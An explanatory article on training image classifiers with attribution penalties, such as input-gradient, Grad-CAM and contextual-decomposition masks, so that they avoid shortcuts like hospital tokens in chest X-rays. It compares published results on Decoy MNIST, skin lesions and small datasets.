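# Using attribution penalties to test whether a model has learned the intended features

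## What are attributions, and why train a model on them?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) mattered to the output. Researchers mostly compute these scores after training, to inspect a finished model. Since about 2017, some have also used them during training, by penalizing scores that fall on the wrong parts of the input. They hope the model will stop using cues that work only on its training data. If its accuracy then rises on data where those cues fail, that looks like a sign that it has learned what its designers intended.

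### A shortcut in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) shows the problem that the penalty is meant to solve. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They trained a convolutional network, the standard image model at the time, on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

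The network achieved much of its 0.931 score by telling the two hospitals apart. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, while ranking the pooled images by hospital alone scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both places. Its heat maps had high values on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

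Those heat maps show only that the cue was available. Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the pneumonia networks used it by setting the disease rates themselves. When 5% of the images from both Mount Sinai and NIH showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's.

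A shortcut is a cue like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. The intended feature is the property of the input that the designers want the model to use, in this case the signs of pneumonia in the lungs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use shape, but the network learned to use position, and the training data contained no pictures that this rule would get wrong.

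An ordinary test would not have exposed it either. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so any shortcut in the first is also present in the second. The failure appears only under distribution shift, when the data the model is given differ systematically from the data it learned from. A shifted test set creates this deliberately by breaking or reversing the shortcut's relation to the label, for example by placing stars and moons in any position. The Indiana X-rays are a natural and messier example, because the patients and the labelling procedure differed along with the hospital.

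### Four ways to compute an attribution

A model f turns an input x with d parts into a number, such as the score for one class. An attribution method returns a list of d numbers, one for each part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. For an image, the list forms another picture, called a saliency map. Four methods come up often in work on attribution penalties.

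The simplest attribution is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight is a fair measure of its pixel's importance. A linear function approximates a deep network near any given image, and the function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values and, for colour images, keep the largest of the three channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

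A small change can be misleading, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and yet the output would have been 0 instead of 1 had x been 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

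$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient computations for each input, and its results depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel gets a score of zero however the model uses it.

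Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". The method is slow because each position of the square needs a separate run of the network. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, blank out the cells of a 15 × 15 grid one at a time, which takes 225 runs per image. A partly covered picture is also unlike anything in the training data. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, add that the positions of the greyed-out pixels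 can themselves carry a signal, and show that certain patterns of grey can push a network towards a wrong label.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, uses the output of a network's last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of feature maps, each a grid of responses to one learned pattern at different places in the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map. It adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. With maps Aᵏ and weights αₖ, the result is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The resulting picture is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and has to be stretched to fit the image.

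These methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a map means little unless the reader knows the baseline, path or kind of perturbation used to produce it.

### Faithful maps and convincing maps

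Designers care about reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when a feature is changed, across the inputs of interest. To measure a pneumonia network's reliance on the metal token, one could remove the token from many X-rays, or swap it for another hospital's, and record how the scores change. Attributions are faithful if they correctly measure the model's reliance. A method's definition does not guarantee that its attributions are faithful. Sarpong and Commey point out that the effect of changing a feature from outside is a causal quantity, and that gradient-based methods capture it only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and that seldom hold.

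Whether a map looks right to a person is a separate property, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, applies the same distinction to current language models, where the scores attach to words or word fragments instead of pixels.

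Either property can occur without the other. A heat map may highlight a tumour even though altering the highlighted region hardly changes the prediction, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note for medical images in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to the output of some saliency methods. Conversely, if a network relied on the metal token, a faithful map would have its highest values on the token, and it would be correct even though a radiologist would find it absurd. As Poolpol and colleagues write, faithfulness is relative to the model and not to the task.

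Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference and found that Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with them over 2,510 images. This agreement is weak, though better than that of the older methods they tried. When Poolpol and colleagues scored methods by deleting the image patches with the highest attributions, the ranking depended on what they replaced the patches with. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the input.

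### Masks and regularisation

To penalise attributions on the wrong parts of an input, researchers need a mask that marks those parts. The mask has one entry m for each feature, with m = 1 where the feature should not matter and m = 0 elsewhere. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines its annotations this way and allows each training example to have its own mask or none. In medical imaging, human experts typically outline the region that contains the relevant anatomy, and everything outside the outline gets m = 1. In artificial datasets, the researchers know where the shortcut is because they planted it. When nobody can supply a mask, Ross and colleagues build one from the places where an earlier model had its largest gradients, so that the next model has to find a different rule.

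Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deleting the masked features because even experts can draw imprecise masks. Masks are even harder to use when a shortcut has no specific location. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, presumably because scanners and image processing leave traces across the whole picture. Masking only the metal token would leave most of that information visible, while masking all of the information would also cover the lungs.

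The penalty is a form of regularisation, a much older family of techniques. Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, to reduce a loss, which measures the error on the training data. Many settings of the weights may fit those data about equally well. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some of these settings, usually the simpler or smoother ones, in the hope of better predictions on new data. The standard example is weight decay, which adds to the loss a small constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Cutting a weight from 2 to 1 lowers the added term by 3λ, whereas cutting one from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.03λ, so weights stay large only where they reduce the error enough to offset the increase in that term.

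Weight decay carries no information about which features the designers intended the network to use. Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia networks with it, and the networks still relied on cues about which hospital an X-ray came from. An attribution penalty is also a regulariser, but it is meant to supply this information through a mask that marks which features to penalise. If the mask covers every feature, the penalty only encourages small gradients in general and no longer distinguishes intended features from unintended ones.

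### From the mask to better accuracy

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing the explanations to agree with expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. They train the network on the usual loss plus a penalty that grows with the input gradient on masked features.

For this to end in better predictions, four things have to happen in turn, and each can fail while the others hold.

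1. The mask marks the right features. It fails to do so if it misses the shortcut, as a mask over the metal token would miss the other traces of the hospital, or if it covers part of the intended feature.

2. The penalty changes the attributions. If its weight in the loss is too small, the network can accept the penalty and keep the shortcut. Attributions may also shrink on the training images and stay large on new ones.

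3. Reliance changes along with the attributions. This is where faithfulness comes in. The flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues has a gradient of zero at x = 2 while its output still depends on x, and a network could in principle satisfy a gradient penalty in the same way.

4. Accuracy on shifted data rises. A network that gives up one shortcut may turn to another that nobody has masked, or the intended feature may be too hard to learn from the data at hand.

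Accuracy is the easiest of the four to measure, and researchers can also compute attributions on new images and compare them with the masks. Measuring reliance takes more work because researchers have to change the feature itself and leave the rest of the input alone. Accuracy on shifted data can also rise for reasons unrelated to the mask, for example because any gradient penalty makes the network smoother. So a network can improve on a shifted test set and still rely on the shortcut.

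## How does a penalty on attributions work?

Many later attribution penalties build on the one that Ross and colleagues published in 2017, which adds a single term to an ordinary training loss. For N training examples with D features each and K possible classes, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

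The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. The network assigns class k the probability ŷ, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the cross-entropy for each example is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The last term is weight decay on the network's weights θ.

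The middle term is the attribution penalty. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes and takes the derivative of this sum with respect to each input value. Multiplying by the mask m keeps only the derivatives of the masked features. The term then squares these derivatives and adds them up. If an example has no mask, m is 0 for every feature, so the example adds nothing to the penalty.

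In a linear classifier with two classes, the score is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and its derivative with respect to feature d is the weight w_d. The penalty is proportional to the sum of w_d² over the masked features, which makes it weight decay applied only to those features' weights.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. The derivative with respect to a pixel depends on the weights in every layer and on the rest of the image, so each training step takes more work. A forward pass computes the probabilities, and a backward pass computes their derivatives with respect to the pixels, which are used to calculate the penalty. To find how each weight should change to lower the penalty, the training software then differentiates these derivatives with respect to the weights. Ordinary training doesn't need this second differentiation.

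Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that this more than doubles the memory needed, and add that every component of the network must be twice differentiable. This requirement is less strict in practice, since Ross and colleagues trained networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. A unit that computes v·ReLU(wx) has the input derivative vw whenever it is active, which changes smoothly with both weights. The penalty also slows training. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained a small convolutional network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) in 96 seconds without the penalty and 492 seconds with it.

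Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant features because a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the network assigns to different classes. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero everywhere. Friedrich and colleagues add that people usually find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to specify the right one, and that rewarding the right region does not stop a network from also using the shortcut.

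### Confident and undecided predictions

The penalty does not press equally hard on all examples. With two classes, a network can output a single score z, called a logit, and turn it into the probability of one class with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The other class has probability 1 − p. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. Adding the two and applying the chain rule gives the quantity that the penalty squares:

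$$\nabla_x\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\nabla_x z$$

At the decision boundary p is 0.5, so this gradient is zero however strongly z depends on the masked features. At p = 0.99 the factor has magnitude 0.98, and the penalty applies at almost full strength. The gradient of the probability itself is p(1 − p)∇z, whose factor p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary and close to zero at p = 0.99. The table compares these two gradients with two other choices, taking p as the probability of the correct class.

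| Output whose gradient the loss penalises | Factor on ∇z | Size at p = 0.5 | Size at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 1 − 2p | 0 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the correct class | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability of the correct class | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training with cross-entropy makes a network confident about most of its training examples, so late in training the penalty of Ross and colleagues works on most of the training set. It has little effect on examples the network is undecided about, where a small change in a shortcut can flip the answer, and it affects them only indirectly, through weights they share with the confident examples.

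Because of this factor, training can lower the penalty in two ways. It can reduce ∇z on the masked features, as intended, or it can move p towards 0.5 without changing how much the model relies on those features. Moving p from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the squared factor from 0.96 to 0.64 but raises the cross-entropy from 0.01 to 0.11. How far training moves p depends on λ.

Penalising the gradient of the probability would leave a worse loophole. Doubling every logit takes p from 0.99 to 0.9999, which doubles ∇z but shrinks the probability gradient about fiftyfold. Cross-entropy also falls on correctly classified examples, so neither term penalises the change. This may be one reason log-probabilities worked best for Ross and colleagues, who report the result without explaining it.

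With more than two classes, the penalised gradient is the sum over classes of (1 − Kpₖ)∇zₖ. The factors (1 − Kpₖ) are all zero only if every class has the same probability, so a network whose probability is divided between two of ten digits is still penalised for using masked pixels. The penalty's weakness at the decision boundary therefore matters most in two-class problems, which include many medical ones.

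Later papers sometimes penalise different quantities under the same name. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the penalty of Ross and colleagues with the gradient of the loss, which has the same size as the quantity in the third row of the table. That version nearly vanishes on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Viviano and colleagues print the formula with the square inside the derivative, which can make the penalty negative if taken literally. Two such studies may therefore get different results even if they use the same masks.

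### How large λ should be

Researchers normally choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which is part of the original data held back from training. This method fails here because the validation data also contain the shortcut. An effective penalty stops the network from using the shortcut even though it still helps predict the validation data, so researchers who rely on validation accuracy will tend to choose a weak penalty.

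Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the penalty term, including its λ, are roughly equal. If the penalty term is much smaller, it may have little effect on training. If it is much larger, the cross-entropy has little effect and the network does no better than guessing. This is consistent with the second loophole above, since a network that gives every class the same probability has zero penalty. In their test, accuracy on shifted data was highest where the two terms were initially similar in size, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

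They used the rule to choose λ = 1,000 in most experiments, but that value does not carry over to other data. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network function has gradients 255 times smaller, and λ has to be about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect. The right λ also depends on the kind of attribution. On one set of small images, Friedrich and colleagues settled on λ = 10 for the penalty of Ross and colleagues, 1 for a Grad-CAM version and 1,000,000 for a penalty on contextual decomposition, a method explained below.

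They chose these values by their accuracy on the shifted test set, which designers would not have unless they already knew how the shortcut would fail. Ross and colleagues' rule needs no such data. Friedrich and colleagues also had trouble training when the two terms were very different in size, which supports the rule. However, similar sizes are not evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

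### Finding another explanation

For cases where nobody can say which features to mask, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation. They first train a network without a mask and compute its input gradients on every training example. In each example, they mask the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67, which tended to mask 2 to 5% of the features. They train a second network with this mask, add its most important features to the mask and train a third. They repeat this until accuracy drops or the attributions stop changing. An expert then looks through the resulting networks and picks one.

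One experiment used artificial images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify every image. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. A second network, penalised for attributions to the corners, learned the top-row rule. A third, penalised for attributions to the pixels used by either rule, could only guess.

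The same images give an idea of how many masks a person would have to draw. Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 images with hand-made masks on the corners, 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

The procedure masks whatever the previous network used, whether that was a shortcut or the intended feature. The second network therefore differs from the first but is not necessarily better, and the expert judges at the end of the procedure instead of the beginning.

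Penalising a second network's gradients on the features the first network used can also fail to produce a different network. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone separates the classes, but the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both. The mask then covers both features, so the penalty only gives the second network a general preference for small gradients. Ross instead trains the networks at the same time and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients v and w, (v·w)²/(|v|²|w|²). This is zero when the gradients are at right angles, and in the example it led one network to use the first feature and the other to use the second.

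### Penalties on other attributions

**GradMask.** Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, designed their penalty for medical images with two classes, healthy (ŷ₀) and unhealthy (ŷ₁). The simpler version penalises the gradient of ŷ₁ outside the lesion. The other penalises the contrast between the two outputs:

$$\Big\|\, m\cdot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2$$

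The contrast version does not penalise a change in the image that raises both outputs equally, because such a change does not affect the decision. If the outputs are logits, as in the account of Viviano and colleagues, their difference is the z of the two-class derivation. GradMask then corresponds to the last row of the table, and its penalty is as strong at the decision boundary as anywhere else. It also penalises the length of the gradient vector without squaring it, so the pressure stays the same until the gradient reaches zero, whereas the pressure from a squared penalty fades as the gradient shrinks. GradMask requires an annotator to outline the lesion.

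**Contextual decomposition.** Rieger and colleagues wanted to penalise groups of features and avoid the second derivative. Contextual decomposition splits the network's logits into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features and a part γ for everything else. At the input, β contains the group and γ the remaining features. A layer that only multiplies and adds can process the two parts separately, and a nonlinear layer needs a rule for dividing its output between them. The penalty compares the β of each group S in each example i with a target t:

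$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

The annotator supplies the groups and their targets, usually zero for a shortcut. A simple program can sometimes do this. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose average colour differed clearly from skin. Unlike a mask over input gradients, the method can also set the target importance of every individual pixel to zero and leave combinations of pixels free, which pushes a network to use shape instead of colour.

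Later measurements have not shown the large savings in time and memory over gradient penalties that Rieger and colleagues expected. They expected these savings because β is computed in a forward pass. Erion and colleagues attribute the reported advantage over their own method to errors in Rieger and colleagues' reimplementation. Friedrich and colleagues measured 451 seconds for contextual decomposition and 492 for the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but contextual decomposition needed the most graphics memory of the six methods they compared.

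**Expected gradients.** Erion and colleagues wanted the advantages of integrated gradients over input gradients at a cost that training can bear. Expected gradients take the baseline x′ at random from the training data D and the position α on the path at random between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

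During training, a single random draw per example has reportedly been enough, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient computation per step. If the penalty squares the attribution, however, the errors don't fully average out, because the square of a noisy estimate is on average the true square plus the variance of the noise. Such a penalty also counts gradients that would cancel along the path, so it can be large even when the attribution is small.

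This method can use a mask like the others, but Erion and colleagues mainly use it with preferences that need no mask. For images, they penalise differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. For gene data, they penalise the sum of W_ij(φ_i − φ_j)² over pairs of genes, where φ_i is the average absolute attribution of gene i and W_ij measures how closely genes i and j are related, according to a published database of gene interactions. A third penalty favours networks that concentrate their attributions on a few features. None of the three penalties identifies a particular feature as a shortcut.

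**Grad-CAM maps.** *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the loss of Ross and colleagues but takes the derivative with respect to the output of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The first derivative then passes through only the final layers. The version of Friedrich and colleagues, which penalises the normalised Grad-CAM map itself, took 291 seconds. Penalising this layer is less precise than penalising pixels because each cell responds to a wide patch of the image, so information from a masked corner can reach cells outside the mask. Schramowski and colleagues collect annotations in a loop in which the user sees the network's prediction and map for an image and marks any highlighted region that should not matter.

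Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, work with rectangular boxes around objects, which are much cheaper to draw than exact outlines, and also tried annotating only 1% of the images. A box always includes some background, and this affects the choice of penalty. One common penalty measures the distance between the map and the box, so it asks for equally high attributions everywhere inside, background included. Another rewards high values inside the box and does nothing about those outside, where the shortcut is. Rao and colleagues propose to minimise the share of positive attribution A⁺ that falls on masked pixels:

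$$\frac{\sum_i m_i A^+_i}{\sum_i A^+_i}$$

Training can lower this share by reducing attributions outside the box or by raising them inside. The penalty does not constrain which pixels in the box the network uses. The formula ignores negative attributions, as Grad-CAM does, so if a hospital's metal token counted as evidence against pneumonia, it would add nothing to the penalty on the pneumonia score.

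HINT, which began as a ranking method for visual question answering, also rewards attribution to the relevant region. Friedrich and colleagues implement it as the squared difference between the normalised Grad-CAM map and 1 − m, so the annotator has to mark the relevant region.

Some networks compute attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to the next layer. A penalty can add up the weights on positions that an annotator has marked with an ordinary mask. Because these weights come from the forward pass, the penalty needs no second derivative. Rieger and colleagues caution that attention often differs from an explanation, since a weight describes one step inside the network and not the effect of an input on the output.

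The masks described so far mark where a feature is, so they don't work for a feature with no specific location, such as the faint trace a scanner leaves across a whole X-ray. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) instead uses example images supplied by an annotator, typically 50 to 150, some showing a concept such as a colour or texture and some not. A linear classifier separates the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The penalty is the absolute cosine of the angle between this direction and the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. It is zero when a small step in the concept's direction leaves the loss unchanged.

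## Does constraining attributions improve accuracy on shifted data?

When researchers have planted a shortcut themselves and can mask it exactly, an attribution penalty often restores nearly all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. For shortcuts that occur naturally in photographs, reported gains are mostly small. Where nobody has identified a shortcut and the masks record what people look at, results vary from task to task. Gains are larger for planted shortcuts partly because a penalty that works by removing a shortcut can recover only the accuracy lost to it, and in most of these tests planted shortcuts reduced accuracy far more than natural ones.

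### The first planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues built the best-known test, Decoy MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a dark grey one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

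Their network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. It classified 96% of test images correctly when trained on ordinary MNIST. When trained on the decoy version, it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. This was well above the 10% expected from guessing, partly because the digits are fairly easy to learn. When Ross and colleagues masked the squares and added their penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

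Their other test, Iris-Cancer, joins two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 examples combines 4 measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour, paired so that both sets of measurements predict the label. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network's accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. With a penalty on the flower measurements, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

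Find-another-explanation, which masks whatever the previous network used, also worked on both datasets. On Decoy MNIST, the second network reached normal accuracy even though nobody had marked the squares. In some later rounds, as more of the digit was masked, the networks began to use the squares again.

### Six methods on the same decoys

Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods on Decoy MNIST and on a harder version made from Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. Four methods penalise attributions to the square. They differ in how they compute the attributions, using input gradients, Grad-CAM, influence functions (which require second derivatives) or contextual decomposition. HINT rewards attributions to the digit or garment. The last method leaves the loss unchanged and adds corrected copies of the training images, in which random values replace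 the square. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no decoys in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
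| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Corrected copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

Every method recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digits, but the results differed on the clothing images. There, the input-gradient penalty closed the whole 31-point gap, while the Grad-CAM and contextual-decomposition penalties closed about 60 to 66% of it. Those two penalties made the network less dependent on the square but also worse at the task, lowering accuracy on the training images to about 90%, from 99.5% under ordinary training. Corrected copies, which don't use attributions, did about as well as the better penalties.

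HINT did not improve accuracy on the clothing images. Its network reached 99.0% on the training images and 58.2% on the test images, much like a network trained without correction. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the shortcut, which fits the earlier point that a network can use both. But HINT gained 21 points on the same images when its masks marked only the top half of the relevant region, so the failure may be due more to the details of the masks or the training than to rewards in general.

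Friedrich and colleagues also gave the other methods masks that covered only half of each square. With these, the input-gradient penalty still gained 19.6 points on the digits and 24.2 on the clothing, compared with 19.9 and 31.1 with complete masks. They count this as robustness to imperfect annotation. It is also puzzling, because the uncovered half is the same shade of grey and predicts the label equally well. The penalty may still work because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so weakening a filter's response to one half also weakens its response to the other. Corrected copies gained only 6.7 and 3.4 points with half masks, because half of the square remained visible in every image.

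The input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy squares. It also worked when Friedrich and colleagues introduced it after 50 epochs of ordinary training, when the network already depended on the squares. The penalties based on influence functions and contextual decomposition failed in that test. These conditions favour the penalties, though, because a simple program can draw the masks, and Friedrich and colleagues tuned the penalties on the shifted test set.

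### Comparing scores from different decoy datasets

Scores on Decoy MNIST from different papers are not comparable, even when the papers use the same penalty. A method that gains 35 points in one paper may be no better than one that gains 20 in another. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, a network without a penalty gets 55%, and the input-gradient penalty adds about 41 points. The corresponding figures are 60.1% and about 39 points for Rieger and colleagues, 78.9% and about 20 points for Friedrich and colleagues, and 63.9% and about 28 points in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025).

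Differences between the networks probably account for much of this. Ross and colleagues used a small fully connected network, Rieger and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues used convolutional networks, and Ghitu and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 512 units. Networks differ in how readily they learn to use a grey square and in how well they classify digits without one. The accuracy measure also matters. Ghitu and colleagues average accuracy over groups of images, and the same network that averages 63.9% gets only 22.4% in its worst group.

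The test sets also differ in what they do to the shortcut. Suppose a network recognises ten digits using only the shortcut. It will be right about 10% of the time if the test set assigns shades at random, and almost never if the test set reverses them. If the test images have no square, its answers depend on how it responds to images unlike any in its training data.

Rieger and colleagues also tested attribution penalties on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test images. A network trained without a penalty scored 0.2% on the test images. Penalising the importance of single pixels with contextual decomposition raised this to 31.0%, while an input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. A penalty on expected gradients reached 10.0%, but only because the network gave the same answer for every image. A gain on this test therefore does not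 by itself show that a network has learned the intended features, since a network that has learned nothing can score higher than one that relies on colour.

A more useful figure is the share of the lost accuracy that a method recovers, measured against the same network trained on data without the shortcut. Comparisons between methods are more reliable within one set of experiments. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) report 20 to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method, and Ghitu and colleagues report a further 20% reduction.

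### Small training sets

The decoy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 60,000 training images each. Masks might help more when images are scarce, because more rules fit a small dataset. Ross and colleagues found some support for this with artificial 5 × 5 images that a network could classify by either the corners or the top row. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. When they masked the corners instead, accuracy fell unless the training set was large, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

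In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tested the idea on less artificial images and found little benefit from an input-gradient penalty. They trained 30 networks in each condition on three two-class tasks: telling upward-pointing triangles from downward-pointing ones, drawings of foxes from drawings of cats, and photographs of Indigo Buntings from photographs of Blue Grosbeaks, two birds that differ mainly in beak size. For each image they marked a small region that was enough to decide the class, such as the beak.

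With balanced classes and no planted shortcut, training with the penalty was more accurate than training on labels alone in four of nine combinations of task and training-set size. It did best on the birds, where networks trained on 60 photographs reached 74.9% accuracy with the penalty and 68.4% without it, but the standard deviation between networks was about 18 points. With 100 training triangles, accuracy was lower with the penalty (64.3%) than without it (68.7%).

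They then added coloured or grey squares to the training images but not the test images. On foxes and cats, with 1,000 training images, the squares lowered the accuracy of networks trained on labels alone from 83.7% to 60.1%. The penalty recovered almost none of this loss, giving 60.5%. On the birds, accuracy was 73.3% with the penalty and 69.8% with labels alone. This gain does not show that the penalty removed a shortcut, because the squares had not lowered accuracy on the birds, where networks trained on labels alone had reached 68.4% without them.

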